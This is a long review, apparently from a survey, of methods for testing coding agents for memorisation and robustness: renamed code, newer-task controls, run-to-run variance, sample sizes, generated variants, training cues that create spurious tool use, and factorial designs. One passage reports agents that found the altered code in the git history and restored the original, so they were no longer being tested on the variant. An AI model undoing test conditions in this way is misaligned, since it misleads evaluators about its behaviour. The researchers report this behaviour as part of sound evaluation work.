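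The models in this experiment were well below the best available. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. A stronger agent might lose less because it explores better, or lose more because it remembers more, and we can't tell which from these results.

### Rewording and missing information

Rewriting the issue text made almost no difference to success, although DeepSeek took a third more actions. The agents may still have been relying on memories of the issues, because a model that has memorised an issue may recognise it in different words.

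In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much of the accuracy gained by training on benchmark questions remains when the questions are reworded. They trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions, mostly to see what a paraphrase test would miss. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, relative to questions kept out of training. A test that compares the original with a paraphrase would detect only the 6-point difference, and they estimate that it would miss 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). Their questions were school arithmetic problems, so the share could differ for software issues, but the result makes the small effect of rewriting the issues weak evidence against memorisation.

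A more drastic rewrite could disguise the issue better, but it may also remove information. The chat-style requests in *Saving SWE-Bench* raise this problem because people often leave details out of chat messages. If the rewritten request leaves them out too, an agent can fail because it lacks those details, whether or not it had memorised the original report.

Missing information alone can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite SWE-bench issues so that they omitted information such as error messages or the expected behaviour. Across 700 of the rewritten issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. That 20-point drop is larger than any in the SchrodingerRepo experiment, even though the rewriting was meant to remove information rather than familiarity.

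*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) found that missing error information had the strongest association with failure, though the ranking was uncertain. Its findings also suggest that agents rely heavily on clues about a bug's location and on suggested fixes when an issue contains them. A rewriter could easily treat such details as inessential.

Giving back the information removed from a task can test whether its absence caused a drop in performance. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues replaced issues with vague summaries and required agents to question a simulated user who had the full text. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. This suggests much of Claude's loss on the summaries came from missing details. However, the simulated user also knew which files needed changing,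 so it could reveal more than the summaries had removed.

### Renaming removes information too

A programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the class involves database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. A competent programmer who had never seen Django would probably take longer to find their way around the renamed project, so renaming may lower success even in an agent with no memory of the original.

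Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found signs of both effects. They asked models to summarise Python classes before and after replacing the names with uninformative ones. GPT-4o's score for describing the purpose of a class fell from 87.3 to 58.7. It recognised one program as a Minesweeper game from its names, but without them it could only describe the code line by line.

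They also tested for memorisation by asking models to predict what benchmark programs would output for new inputs. Sometimes a model gave the output for the benchmark's original input instead. On one set of programs, Llama 4 Maverick did this 9 times with the original names, 5 times with names made of lookalike characters, and 3 times with misleading names. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence that familiar names can trigger memorised answers.

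The extra exploration in the SchrodingerRepo experiment doesn't settle the question. An agent might explore more because it can no longer rely on memory, because it has lost a useful clue, or both. Agents also opened many more files in *RepoMirage*, where Li and colleagues had made the information harder to find.

The names an agent writes are a more direct sign of memory. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) renamed up to nineteen symbols in a software library and recorded whether the agent used each symbol's new name, its old name, both, or an invented one. If an agent writes `QuerySet` when everything it has read uses `LedgerSuite`, the name probably came from its training. A success rate can't distinguish old names from invented ones, because code that uses either one fails.

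### Newer tasks as a control

SchrodingerRepo addresses the objection that its changes made the tasks harder. If they had, success should also fall on issues that the model could not have memorised. The paper tests this with 110 issues from *SWE-rebench*, which records when each issue appeared and compares that date with the release dates of models. All 110 were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 17.27% of them both in their original form and with all four changes.

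Opoku and Banahene give a formula that makes the logic of such a control clear. Let Δ be the drop in success when the tester changes the task. Then

Δ = τ + b

where τ is the part that comes from earlier exposure to the task, and b is the drop that the same model would have shown without any exposure. The tester can measure Δ but not b, so they estimate b from tasks the model has never seen. Opoku and Banahene used private questions for this, and the SchrodingerRepo researchers used newer issues. On the older issues, GPT-5.4-mini's Δ was 11.2 points. If b is zero, as the newer issues suggest, the whole drop comes from exposure.

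But the estimate of b is very uncertain. A success rate of 17.27% on 110 issues is about 19 solved issues. On the older issues, the model lost 24% of its successes (11.2 of 46.8 percentage points). Losing 24% of 19 would mean only four or five fewer solved issues, a difference that could be due to luck. The control also used only one of the four models, so we don't know whether the others would have kept their success rates.

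The number of actions is somewhat better evidence because every run contributes to it, not just the successful ones. GPT-5.4-mini took 8% more actions on the disguised newer issues and 76% more on the disguised older ones. This fits the idea that the disguise kept the agent from using something it remembered. But the gap could also reflect differences between the projects, such as their size or how informative their names were before the disguise.

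Opoku and Banahene allow for such differences by assuming that b on the old tasks is within some distance ρ of b_C, its value on the control tasks. Leaving random error aside, τ then lies between Δ − b_C − ρ and Δ − b_C + ρ. If the effect of renaming and the other changes could differ by up to 5 points between the older and newer issues, exposure would account for between 6.2 and 16.2 points of GPT-5.4-mini's drop. If it could differ by more than 11.2 points, the results would be compatible with no effect of exposure. Because ρ can't be estimated from the data, Opoku and Banahene report their conclusions for a range of values fixed in advance.

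There are two good reasons to expect some difference here. The model solved far fewer of the newer issues, so they were probably harder, and its success rate had less room to fall. A new issue may also come from an old project whose files and names the model knows very well, even though it can't have memorised the fix. Renaming would then remove something the model remembers, even in the control. The researchers did find that the disguises added more work in popular, long-established projects.

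In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on Java bugs. They gave models a faulty function and information about a failing test, and asked for a fix. They repeated the task after replacing names in the code with synonyms and restructuring it, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. On an older set of bugs, all seven models did 4.0 to 16.0 points worse on the changed code. On bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did very slightly better on the changed code, while GPT-4o-mini did 8.7 points worse.

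The pattern resembles the SchrodingerRepo result, and the control has similar weaknesses. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in their original form, which left 15 to 37 newer bugs per model. Those bugs also weren't clearly new to the models, because they date from January to October 2023 and the paper gives the models' training cutoffs as October and November of that year.

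For four open models, they could also measure how predictable the original code was to each model. Code that a model has memorised tends to be very predictable to it. The drop was largest for the most predictable code, as we'd expect if memory was involved. In three of the models, however, the drop grew again for the least predictable code, which suggests that the changes also made unfamiliar code harder for the models.

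A tester can improve the control by writing new tasks to match the old ones. For *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), Asjad wrote 20 new functions to match 25 textbook ones on properties such as the number of variables and the depth of loops. The two sets did not differ significantly on any of the seven properties he compared, though with so few functions a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The new functions averaged 9 lines, compared with 12 for the textbook ones.

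Asjad also measured how much information his changes removed. When he renamed each variable consistently, all the links between uses of the same variable survived. When he picked a new name at random for every occurrence, only 28% of those links survived. Measuring this before the experiment can show whether a change leaves the program readable or scrambles it. The measure doesn't capture what a name means, so `QuerySet` and `LedgerSuite` would get the same score.

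Another approach is to compare models trained before and after a benchmark came out, but newer models are usually also more capable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found a stable effect this way only after balancing the groups for ability. It's safer to compare how much the same model's score drops on old and new tasks.

The best control is to decide what the model has seen. Bisharat and colleagues split their TLA+ tasks into two halves and trained one copy of a model on each half, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They could then calculate

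(drop on seen tasks) − (drop on unseen tasks)

The drop on unseen tasks is the effect of working with new names. Subtracting it from the drop on seen tasks leaves the effect of memory. Statisticians call this a difference in differences.

With the verifier that ignored names, renaming lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen and by about 8.2 points on tasks it had seen. The 95% interval for that 3.3-point difference ran from −0.2 to 7.3. For Gemma 4 31B, the drop was 1.3 points on unseen tasks and 3.6 points larger on seen ones, and both intervals included zero. The effect of memory was clear in another measure. Training made the correct specifications more predictable to the models, and renaming removed about half of that gain.

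These models wrote specifications in a single attempt and were trained only briefly on the tasks, so the figures don't transfer directly to agents working on Django. But they show how misleading a simple comparison can be. A tester who knew only that Qwen had seen the tasks and lost 8.2 points after renaming might have attributed the whole drop to memory, when unfamiliar names alone caused more than half of it.

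## Telling a real effect from chance

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug, then fails on a variant in which the tester has renamed a few files. The renaming may have caused the failure, but the agent might also have failed on a second attempt at the original. If it succeeds 80% of the time on both versions and runs once on each, it will pass the original and fail the variant 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Across 100 such tasks, about 16 would seem to show that the agent relies on the original file names, even though it doesn't.

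Selecting tasks can make chance look like a real effect. If the tester keeps only the tasks that the agent solved in its one baseline run, the baseline score is 100% by construction. An agent that solves each of these tasks 80% of the time will then score about 80% on the variants, even if the changes have no effect. It's fine to choose tasks this way, but the tester then needs new baseline runs.

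### Variation in an unchanged environment

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary when the setup stays the same. They ran three models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

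At temperature 0, a model should always pick the likeliest word, but the scores still varied. Tiny rounding differences in the computers that run the model can change one word, which can change the rest of the run. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

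*WatchPoint* (2026) reports a similar result for web development. When the researchers ran the same model twice at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. The variation is often concentrated in certain tasks. In five identical runs reported in *AgentLens* (2026), the agent passed 15 of 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

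### What the tester is trying to estimate

Since a single run is partly luck, the tester needs to estimate probabilities. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, define the quantities for this. In slightly simplified notation, for one task:

- p₀ is the probability that a run in the original environment succeeds.
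- p(v) is the probability that a run on variant v succeeds.
- μ is the average of p(v) over all the variants that the tester's method could produce, weighted by how often it produces them.
- Δ = p₀ − μ is the degradation.

For example, an agent might succeed 80% of the time on the original, 90% on half of the variants and 50% on the other half. Then μ, the average success rate across the variants, is 70%, and Δ, the drop from the original, is 10 points. Both depend on how the tester makes the variants, so an agent can have a large Δ for renamed files and a Δ of zero for reordered functions.

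### How many runs it takes

Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 baseline runs and 12 of 20 variant runs. The estimated degradation is 80% − 60% = 20 points, which looks serious. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.141

or about 14 points. A 95% interval, from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of experiments, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives these formulas for comparing language models. Here the interval runs from −8 to 48 points. It includes zero, so the results could come from an agent that the change doesn't affect at all. They could also come from one that loses nearly half its successes.

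The tester can work out in advance how many runs would be enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no drop, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + μ(1 − μ)] / Δ²

| Fall in success rate | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 |

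Because Δ is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Detecting an 11-point drop, like the one SchrodingerRepo caused in GPT-5.4-mini, takes only about 300 runs per condition.

Far smaller samples are common, and they can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. When they compared two agents on the same model using only three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

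### What pooling over tasks buys

Most testers can't run one task 1,090 times per condition, but they can spread the runs over many tasks. For example, 55 tasks with 20 runs each give 1,100 runs. The tester calculates the degradation on each task and then averages the results.

This can also reduce the number of runs needed. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 34.4% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it had had a 34.4% chance on every task, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. It was lower because the agent almost always solved some tasks and almost never solved others, and such tasks add little noise. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) was about half as large, so about half as many runs would give the same precision. If a tester's own tasks varied as much in difficulty, 550 runs per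 condition might be as precise as 1,090 would otherwise be.

The pooled result applies to the average of these particular tasks. To draw conclusions about other tasks, the tester must also allow for luck in which tasks they picked. Miller shows that if an evaluation has n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term, whereas more tasks reduce both. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from one run per task to four halves the variance, but even unlimited repeats can't remove more than two thirds of it. Treating 20 runs of one task as if they were 20 different tasks would therefore make the interval too narrow.

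### A fresh variant for each run

The same formula answers another practical question. With 20 variant runs to spend on a task, should the tester make one variant and run it 20 times, or make 20 variants and run each once? Mahmud and colleagues prove that fresh variants are better for estimating μ. Let B now be the variance of p(v) between variants and W the average variance between runs of the same variant. With N variants, K runs of each and R = N × K runs in total, the variance of the estimate is

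(B + W/K) / N = (K × B + W) / R

For a fixed R, this is smallest when K = 1. In the earlier example, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the variants and 50% of the time on the rest, B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. Running 20 fresh variants once each gives a standard error of about 10 points. Running one variant 20 times gives 22 points, because the result depends on whether the tester happened to get an easy variant or a hard one. The tester couldn't detect this problem from the runs alone, since on an easy variant they would see a success rate of around 90% and calculate a standard error of only 7 points.

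Repeats are still useful for studying a particular variant. With one run per variant, you can't distinguish an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every variant from one that always succeeds on 70% of the variants and always fails on the rest.

### VDL, a language for generating variants

Mahmud and colleagues built VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for automatically generating fresh variants of a software project. A VDL program takes a project and returns a randomly rewritten copy. It can draw random items from a set or numbers from a range, and it can use conditions and loops, but only one command changes the project. That command applies a transformation from a fixed catalogue to source files and never changes the tests. If every transformation preserves what the code does, every variant behaves the same as the original project.

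The catalogue has 14 transformations for Python. Some resemble a programmer's routine edits, such as swapping the two branches of a condition:

```
# Original              # Variant
if order.paid:          if not order.paid:
    ship(order)             refund(order)
else:                   else:
    refund(order)           ship(order)
```

Other changes add code that nobody would normally write, such as a double negation or a block that can never run. Two of the changes add decoys. One stores a phrase from the issue in an unused variable, and the other adds a method that does nothing but has a name mentioned in the issue. An agent that searches the project for those words will also find the decoys.

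Such changes are harder to make safely in a whole project than in a single function. Replacing a + b with b + a is safe for numbers but not for text, where it changes "ab" to "ba". Even an unused method can change what a program does if the program inspects its own classes. VDL skips any place where it can't confirm a change is safe. The researchers applied each transformation everywhere it could be used in three projects with about 43,000 tests between them, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every variant before giving it to an agent.

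For the experiment, they wrote a program that doesn't aim at any particular weakness. To make a variant, it

1. picks three of the 14 transformations at random;
2. picks a probability between 0 and 1 for each of them;
3. selects the files that the official fix changes, and each other source file with that probability;
4. rewrites 70% of the places in those files where the transformation fits.

The decoys have extra limits on how many files and phrases they can use. The results describe this program's average effect, and a search for the worst variants could find larger drops.

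### Small drops and more work

The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark with longer tasks. Four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) each ran in two scaffolds: mini-SWE agent, which offers only a command line, and OpenCode, which has more tools and can delegate work to other agents. Each of the eight agents attempted every task 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 fresh variants, making 17,280 runs in total. The researchers had chosen tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, but the new baseline runs avoid the selection problem described earlier.

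Counting each agent on each benchmark separately gives 16 configurations. Success fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in six. These are the averages over the four models:

| Scaffold | Verified: original success | Verified: drop | Pro: original success | Pro: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.25 points | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.65 points | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

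If none of the drops were real, about one of the 16 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Six do, which is good evidence that some of the drops are real. But the intervals are approximate and may be slightly too narrow. Mahmud and colleagues also calculated a more cautious bound that holds for any sample size. For a single configuration, its margin is 7 to 8 points, larger than any drop they found. Pooling all 16 configurations gives 8,640 runs per condition. The average drop is then about 2.1 points and the margin about 1.9, so even the cautious bound supports a small overall drop.

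The models' robustness rankings differed between the two scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.2 points). In mini-SWE agent, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points on Verified but 6.7 on Pro, the largest drop in the study. The researchers conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and tasks. That may be right, but each figure is uncertain by a few points either way, about as much as the models differ, so the rankings would change somewhat even if all four models were equally robust. It's safer to conclude that a ranking from one scaffold shouldn't be relied on in another.

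Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. Scores on those three fell by nearly 40 points on average, while scores on the other 23 fell by about 2.5. Some of this concentration is probably luck, since the three were singled out for having the largest drops. Of the 432 comparisons across all agents and tasks, only 14 had an interval that excluded zero, and chance alone could produce around 20. One agent also did 55 points better on the variants of one task. New runs on the extreme tasks would show which of these effects persist.

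The variants affected cost more consistently than success. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost rose for all eight agents, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose clearly only in OpenCode. Part of the increase may come from the extra code that several transformations add and the agent has to read. The rewritten code would also be harder for a human programmer, so the extra cost is not evidence of a hidden dependency.

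### Agents that undid the changes

Some agents detected odd changes to the code. MiniMax, working on the web browser qutebrowser, checked the project's history and found that the latest commit (a saved set of changes) had added the strange code. It then restored the earlier version and made its fix there. In early trials, agents did this so often that the researchers limited how many files the decoys could affect.

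If the agent restores the original code during a run, that run no longer tests the variant. Counting its success would make the agent look less sensitive to the changes than it is. A tester could prevent this by merging the project's history into a single commit, in both the baseline and the variants, so the agent has no earlier version to restore. The tester could also check after each run whether the changes are still there.

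Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely and found other reactions. Claude Opus 4.5 "fixed" some of the odd code as well as the bug, which made its patch larger and riskier. Kimi saw a test fail, blamed a piece of text that a transformation had split in two instead of its own edit, and submitted a wrong fix. The researchers picked many of these runs because they were unusual, so the examples show that such reactions can happen but not how often they do.

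### Finding no effect and showing there is none

If the interval for a drop includes zero, the tester has not found an effect, but there may still be one, since a small enough experiment will almost never find it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model, which takes up less memory, performs as well as the original. Singh examined 16 published claims, and none came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal.

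An equivalence test requires such a margin. The tester might decide that a change of up to 5 points in either direction doesn't matter, then check whether the 90% interval for Δ lies entirely between −5 and 5. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.) In the example with 20 runs per condition, the 90% interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the tester can't conclude that there is a drop or that any change is too small to matter.

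Showing that there is no meaningful effect can take as many runs as finding one. If an agent's true success rate is 80% in both conditions, an equivalence test needs about 1,100 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. For a margin of 2 points, it needs about 6,900 runs per condition.

An average drop near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model had scores only 0.58 points apart, but on 17.66% of the questions, one version was right and the other was wrong. With agents, some such disagreements would be ordinary variation between runs, so the tester would need repeated runs to find the ones caused by the change to the environment.

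### A study that found no clear loss

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 25 tasks from two Java projects (24 for Codex). The thesis changed the code in three cumulative levels. The first replaced about 900 names per task with similar ones suggested by a language model, the second also restructured loops and conditions, and the third also reordered the methods in each class. Each agent ran ten times on the original code and ten times on one fixed variant at each level.

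The score for each run was the percentage of the project's tests that passed. These are the changes from the original, in percentage points:

| Changes made | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Names | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Names and control flow | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Names, control flow and method order | +2.1 | +0.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. When an agent repeated the same task under the same conditions, its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex, more than any difference in the table. Much of this variation came from a few runs in which the agent's code didn't compile and scored zero. For Claude Code, the share of such runs fell from 4.1% on the original to 1.6% after renaming, which accounts for most of the 2.6-point gain. Without those runs, every average was within 0.3 points of the original.

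In one test that compared only rankings, Claude Code did significantly better with all three changes than on the original. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code made the agent explore more. Both agents seemed to read more code in these variants, but the evidence is weak. Claude Code read 15.7% more lines, but that figure came from only 13 tasks.

Drăgoi also ran equivalence tests on individual tasks with a margin of 2.5 points. Claude Code's scores were equivalent on 19 of 25 tasks and Codex's on 13 of 24, with the rest inconclusive. Scores varied most between runs on the inconclusive tasks. A change may also matter most on those tasks, since an agent that solves a task every time can get slightly worse and still solve it.

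The score makes equivalence easier to show. Most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, many of which check features that already worked. If two of 200 tests check the bug fix, an agent that fails to fix the bug but breaks nothing else still scores 99%, only 1 point below a perfect run and well within the margin.

The agents alone cost about $1,200 to run, and the experiment took over 570 hours of computing. Drăgoi concludes that the agents are probably robust in practice, but that results vary too much between runs to prove it.

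### Reconciling the two studies

The results may not conflict. Mahmud and colleagues found no clear drop in 10 of their 16 configurations, and the average drop was only about 2 points. Drăgoi had at most 250 runs per condition for each agent and could easily have missed a drop that small. If each run had simply succeeded or failed, with a success rate around 80% on every task, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions would have extended about 7 points either side of the estimate.

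There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect in the thesis. Its new names were meant to look natural, and it added no decoys or pointless code. The renaming covered only the files in the official fix and those up to two links away, so the agents could still recognise other parts of the project. Each level had just one variant per task, and some variants may have been unusually easy. The agents and programming languages were also different.

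Drăgoi published the raw results, so a first step would be to count a run as successful only if all the required tests passed, as Mahmud and colleagues did. This would show whether the percentage score hid failures to fix the bug. But it wouldn't add runs, so a small drop could still go undetected.

A new experiment could run the same agents on the same tasks with two kinds of variants, one limited to routine edits and the other including decoys and pointless code. Mahmud and colleagues have already written a VDL program for the routine edits but haven't run it. With 20 fresh variants of each kind for 50 or more tasks, the experiment could detect a drop in success of about 5 points. If success fell only with the decoys and pointless code, the choice of changes would explain much of the difference between the studies. If it also fell with routine edits, the thesis probably missed a real effect.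 Detecting a drop as small as 2 points would take several times as many runs.

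## Tracing a difference to its cause, and how counterfactual evaluation differs

Repeated runs can show that a variant changes an agent's behaviour. But a variant may contain several changes, and a run may have many steps, so the tester still has to find out which change mattered and where in the run it took effect. It helps to start with a case where researchers planted the cue, so they knew what they should find.

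### A planted cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that could search the web or run Python code. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 maths problems, where Python helps. Training lasted 30 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

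In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions and left the maths problems unchanged. One cue was the line `Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]`, which looks like a label from a search index but gives no information about whether a question requires a search. An agent could learn to search when it needs facts or to search when it sees the label, and either rule would work in training.

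The paper defines spurious tool use with two conditions. For a question x, a cue a and a tool T,

π(T | x, a) ≫ π(T | x)

P(success | x, T) ≤ P(success | x, not T)

where π is the probability that the agent chooses the tool. In other words, the cue makes the agent much more likely to use T, although T doesn't improve its chance of success. To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues gave the agent each test question with and without the cue and subtracted one tool-call rate from the other. They used maths questions for this, since searching the web is no help there. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that the agents hadn't trained on.

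| Cue | Test questions | Search rate with / without cue | Accuracy with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| `[REFERENCE]` tag | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| `[REFERENCE]` tag | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | 48.8% / 57.4% |
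| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |

The largest increase in needless searches was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. On DeepMath, the same label raised the search rate by 19.9 points but changed accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. A tester who measured only accuracy would have missed the agent's dependence on the label. Detecting a 0.6-point drop in accuracy would take about 108,000 runs per condition, by the sample-size formula for independent runs, while detecting the change in searches would take about 40.

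Yang and colleagues also tried the cues on the untrained model and on an agent trained on the same questions without cues. Neither one's search rate rose by more than 1.8 points, so the other agents' sensitivity to the cues came from training with them.

The answer-format instruction is a less clean test because it asks the agent to put its final answer between two tags. Even the agent trained without cues lost 5.2 points of accuracy on DeepMath when the instruction was present. Some of the lost accuracy in the table may therefore come from the instruction rather than the extra searches.

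### Cues that didn't work

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding code-related cues to the maths problems. These included a `[CODE]` tag and the header of a cell in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which programmers run Python. The cues had little effect on whether agents then ran Python needlessly on factual questions.

There were two possible explanations. The agents had learned the factual task much better, with accuracy on held-out questions rising from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. Or the code cues might simply have been weaker. To separate the explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. These are the largest increases in needless tool calls across the cues and test sets:

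| | Cue suggests search | Cue suggests code |
|---|---|---|
| Cue added to factual questions | 39.2 points (search) | 3.5 points (search) |
| Cue added to maths problems | 2.2 points (Python) | 5.2 points (Python) |

The 5.2-point difference is probably not due to a learned shortcut, because an agent trained without cues showed increases of up to 5.3 points when it saw the same code cue. The effect was large only when the cue suggested search and accompanied the factual questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent forms a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well, and that the shortcut is much stronger when the cue's meaning fits the tool.

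The conclusion about fit is fairly well supported, since the factual task stayed the same while the cues changed. The conclusion about competence is less well supported, because the experiment had only one task that the agents learned and one that they didn't, and the two also differed in subject and tool. Each condition also had only one training run. Training the agents until they improved at maths, then testing the code cues again, would help settle the question.

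The cue didn't have to be perfectly reliable in training to affect the agent. The answer-format instruction increased searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when all the training questions with the cue called for search, by 11.7 points when 80% did, and not at all when 70% did. The threshold could well be different for other cues or longer training.

Finally, the researchers added a penalty for needless tool calls. Another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 of its reward for each one that wasn't. This reduced the cue's effect on searches to at most 0.3 points, and accuracy was generally at least as good as with the cue alone. But Yang and colleagues report these results only for maths questions. An agent that had become too reluctant to search would look just as good on these questions, so the agent should also be tested on questions that require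 a search.

### Changing one feature or several

Testers usually don't know in advance which cue an agent relies on. The simplest way to find it is to change one feature at a time and compare each variant with the baseline, as SchrodingerRepo did before combining its changes. If success drops only in the variant with new file names, the agent probably relies on the names.

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. A coding agent might recognise a famous project from either its file names or its documentation. If the tester changes only one, the agent can still use the other, so neither test would show much effect, even though the agent depends on recognising the project.

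Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time on the original project, 78% with new names, 79% with new documentation, and 60% with both. If the two effects simply added up, success with both changes would be 77%. The missing 17 points are an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the formula for three features of a prompt, its format, persona and urgency:

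I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ_f + Δ_p + Δ_u)

Y is the result with all three changes, Y₀ is the baseline, and each Δ is the effect of one change alone. The paper calls I the three-way interaction, but that term also includes any interactions between two of the features. To separate them, the tester also has to test each pair of changes together. With three versions of each feature, the full experiment has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conditions.

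The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten features with two versions each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but six settings are enough to include every pair of values at least once. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe how to build such a set, which is called a covering array. One setting changes nothing. Each feature then changes in a different three of the other five settings, and since there are exactly ten ways to choose three out of five, there are enough for ten features:

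| Setting | Features changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

For features 1 and 2, for example, setting 1 changes neither, setting 2 changes both, setting 4 changes only feature 1, and setting 5 changes only feature 2. All four combinations also occur for every other pair of features.

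However, covering a pair doesn't measure its effect. If the agent fails only in setting 2, the cause could be features 1 and 6 together, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4, since each of those pairs changes together only in that setting. It could also be a feature that matters only when another is unchanged, or a combination of three or more. The six settings may reveal a failure, but the tester needs further runs to find its cause.

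A tester needs at least 56 settings to estimate all the single and pairwise effects of ten features, because there are 56 unknowns: one average, ten single effects and 45 pairwise effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used the same approach with five ingredients of language-model training, each switched on or off. It ran 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that the 16 unknowns (one average, five single effects and ten pairwise effects) could be separated. Even then, the results are reliable only if interactions among three or more ingredients are small.

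A tester who ignores interactions can use far fewer settings. According to *Plackett-Burman Designs*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, 12 settings are enough to estimate ten single effects. Each feature changes in half of the settings, so every run helps to measure all ten. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% takes about 290 runs per condition, so testing ten features separately against a shared baseline would take about 3,200 runs, while the 12 settings would take about 600 in total. But any interactions get mixed into the estimates, so a feature may seem to matter only because two others interact.

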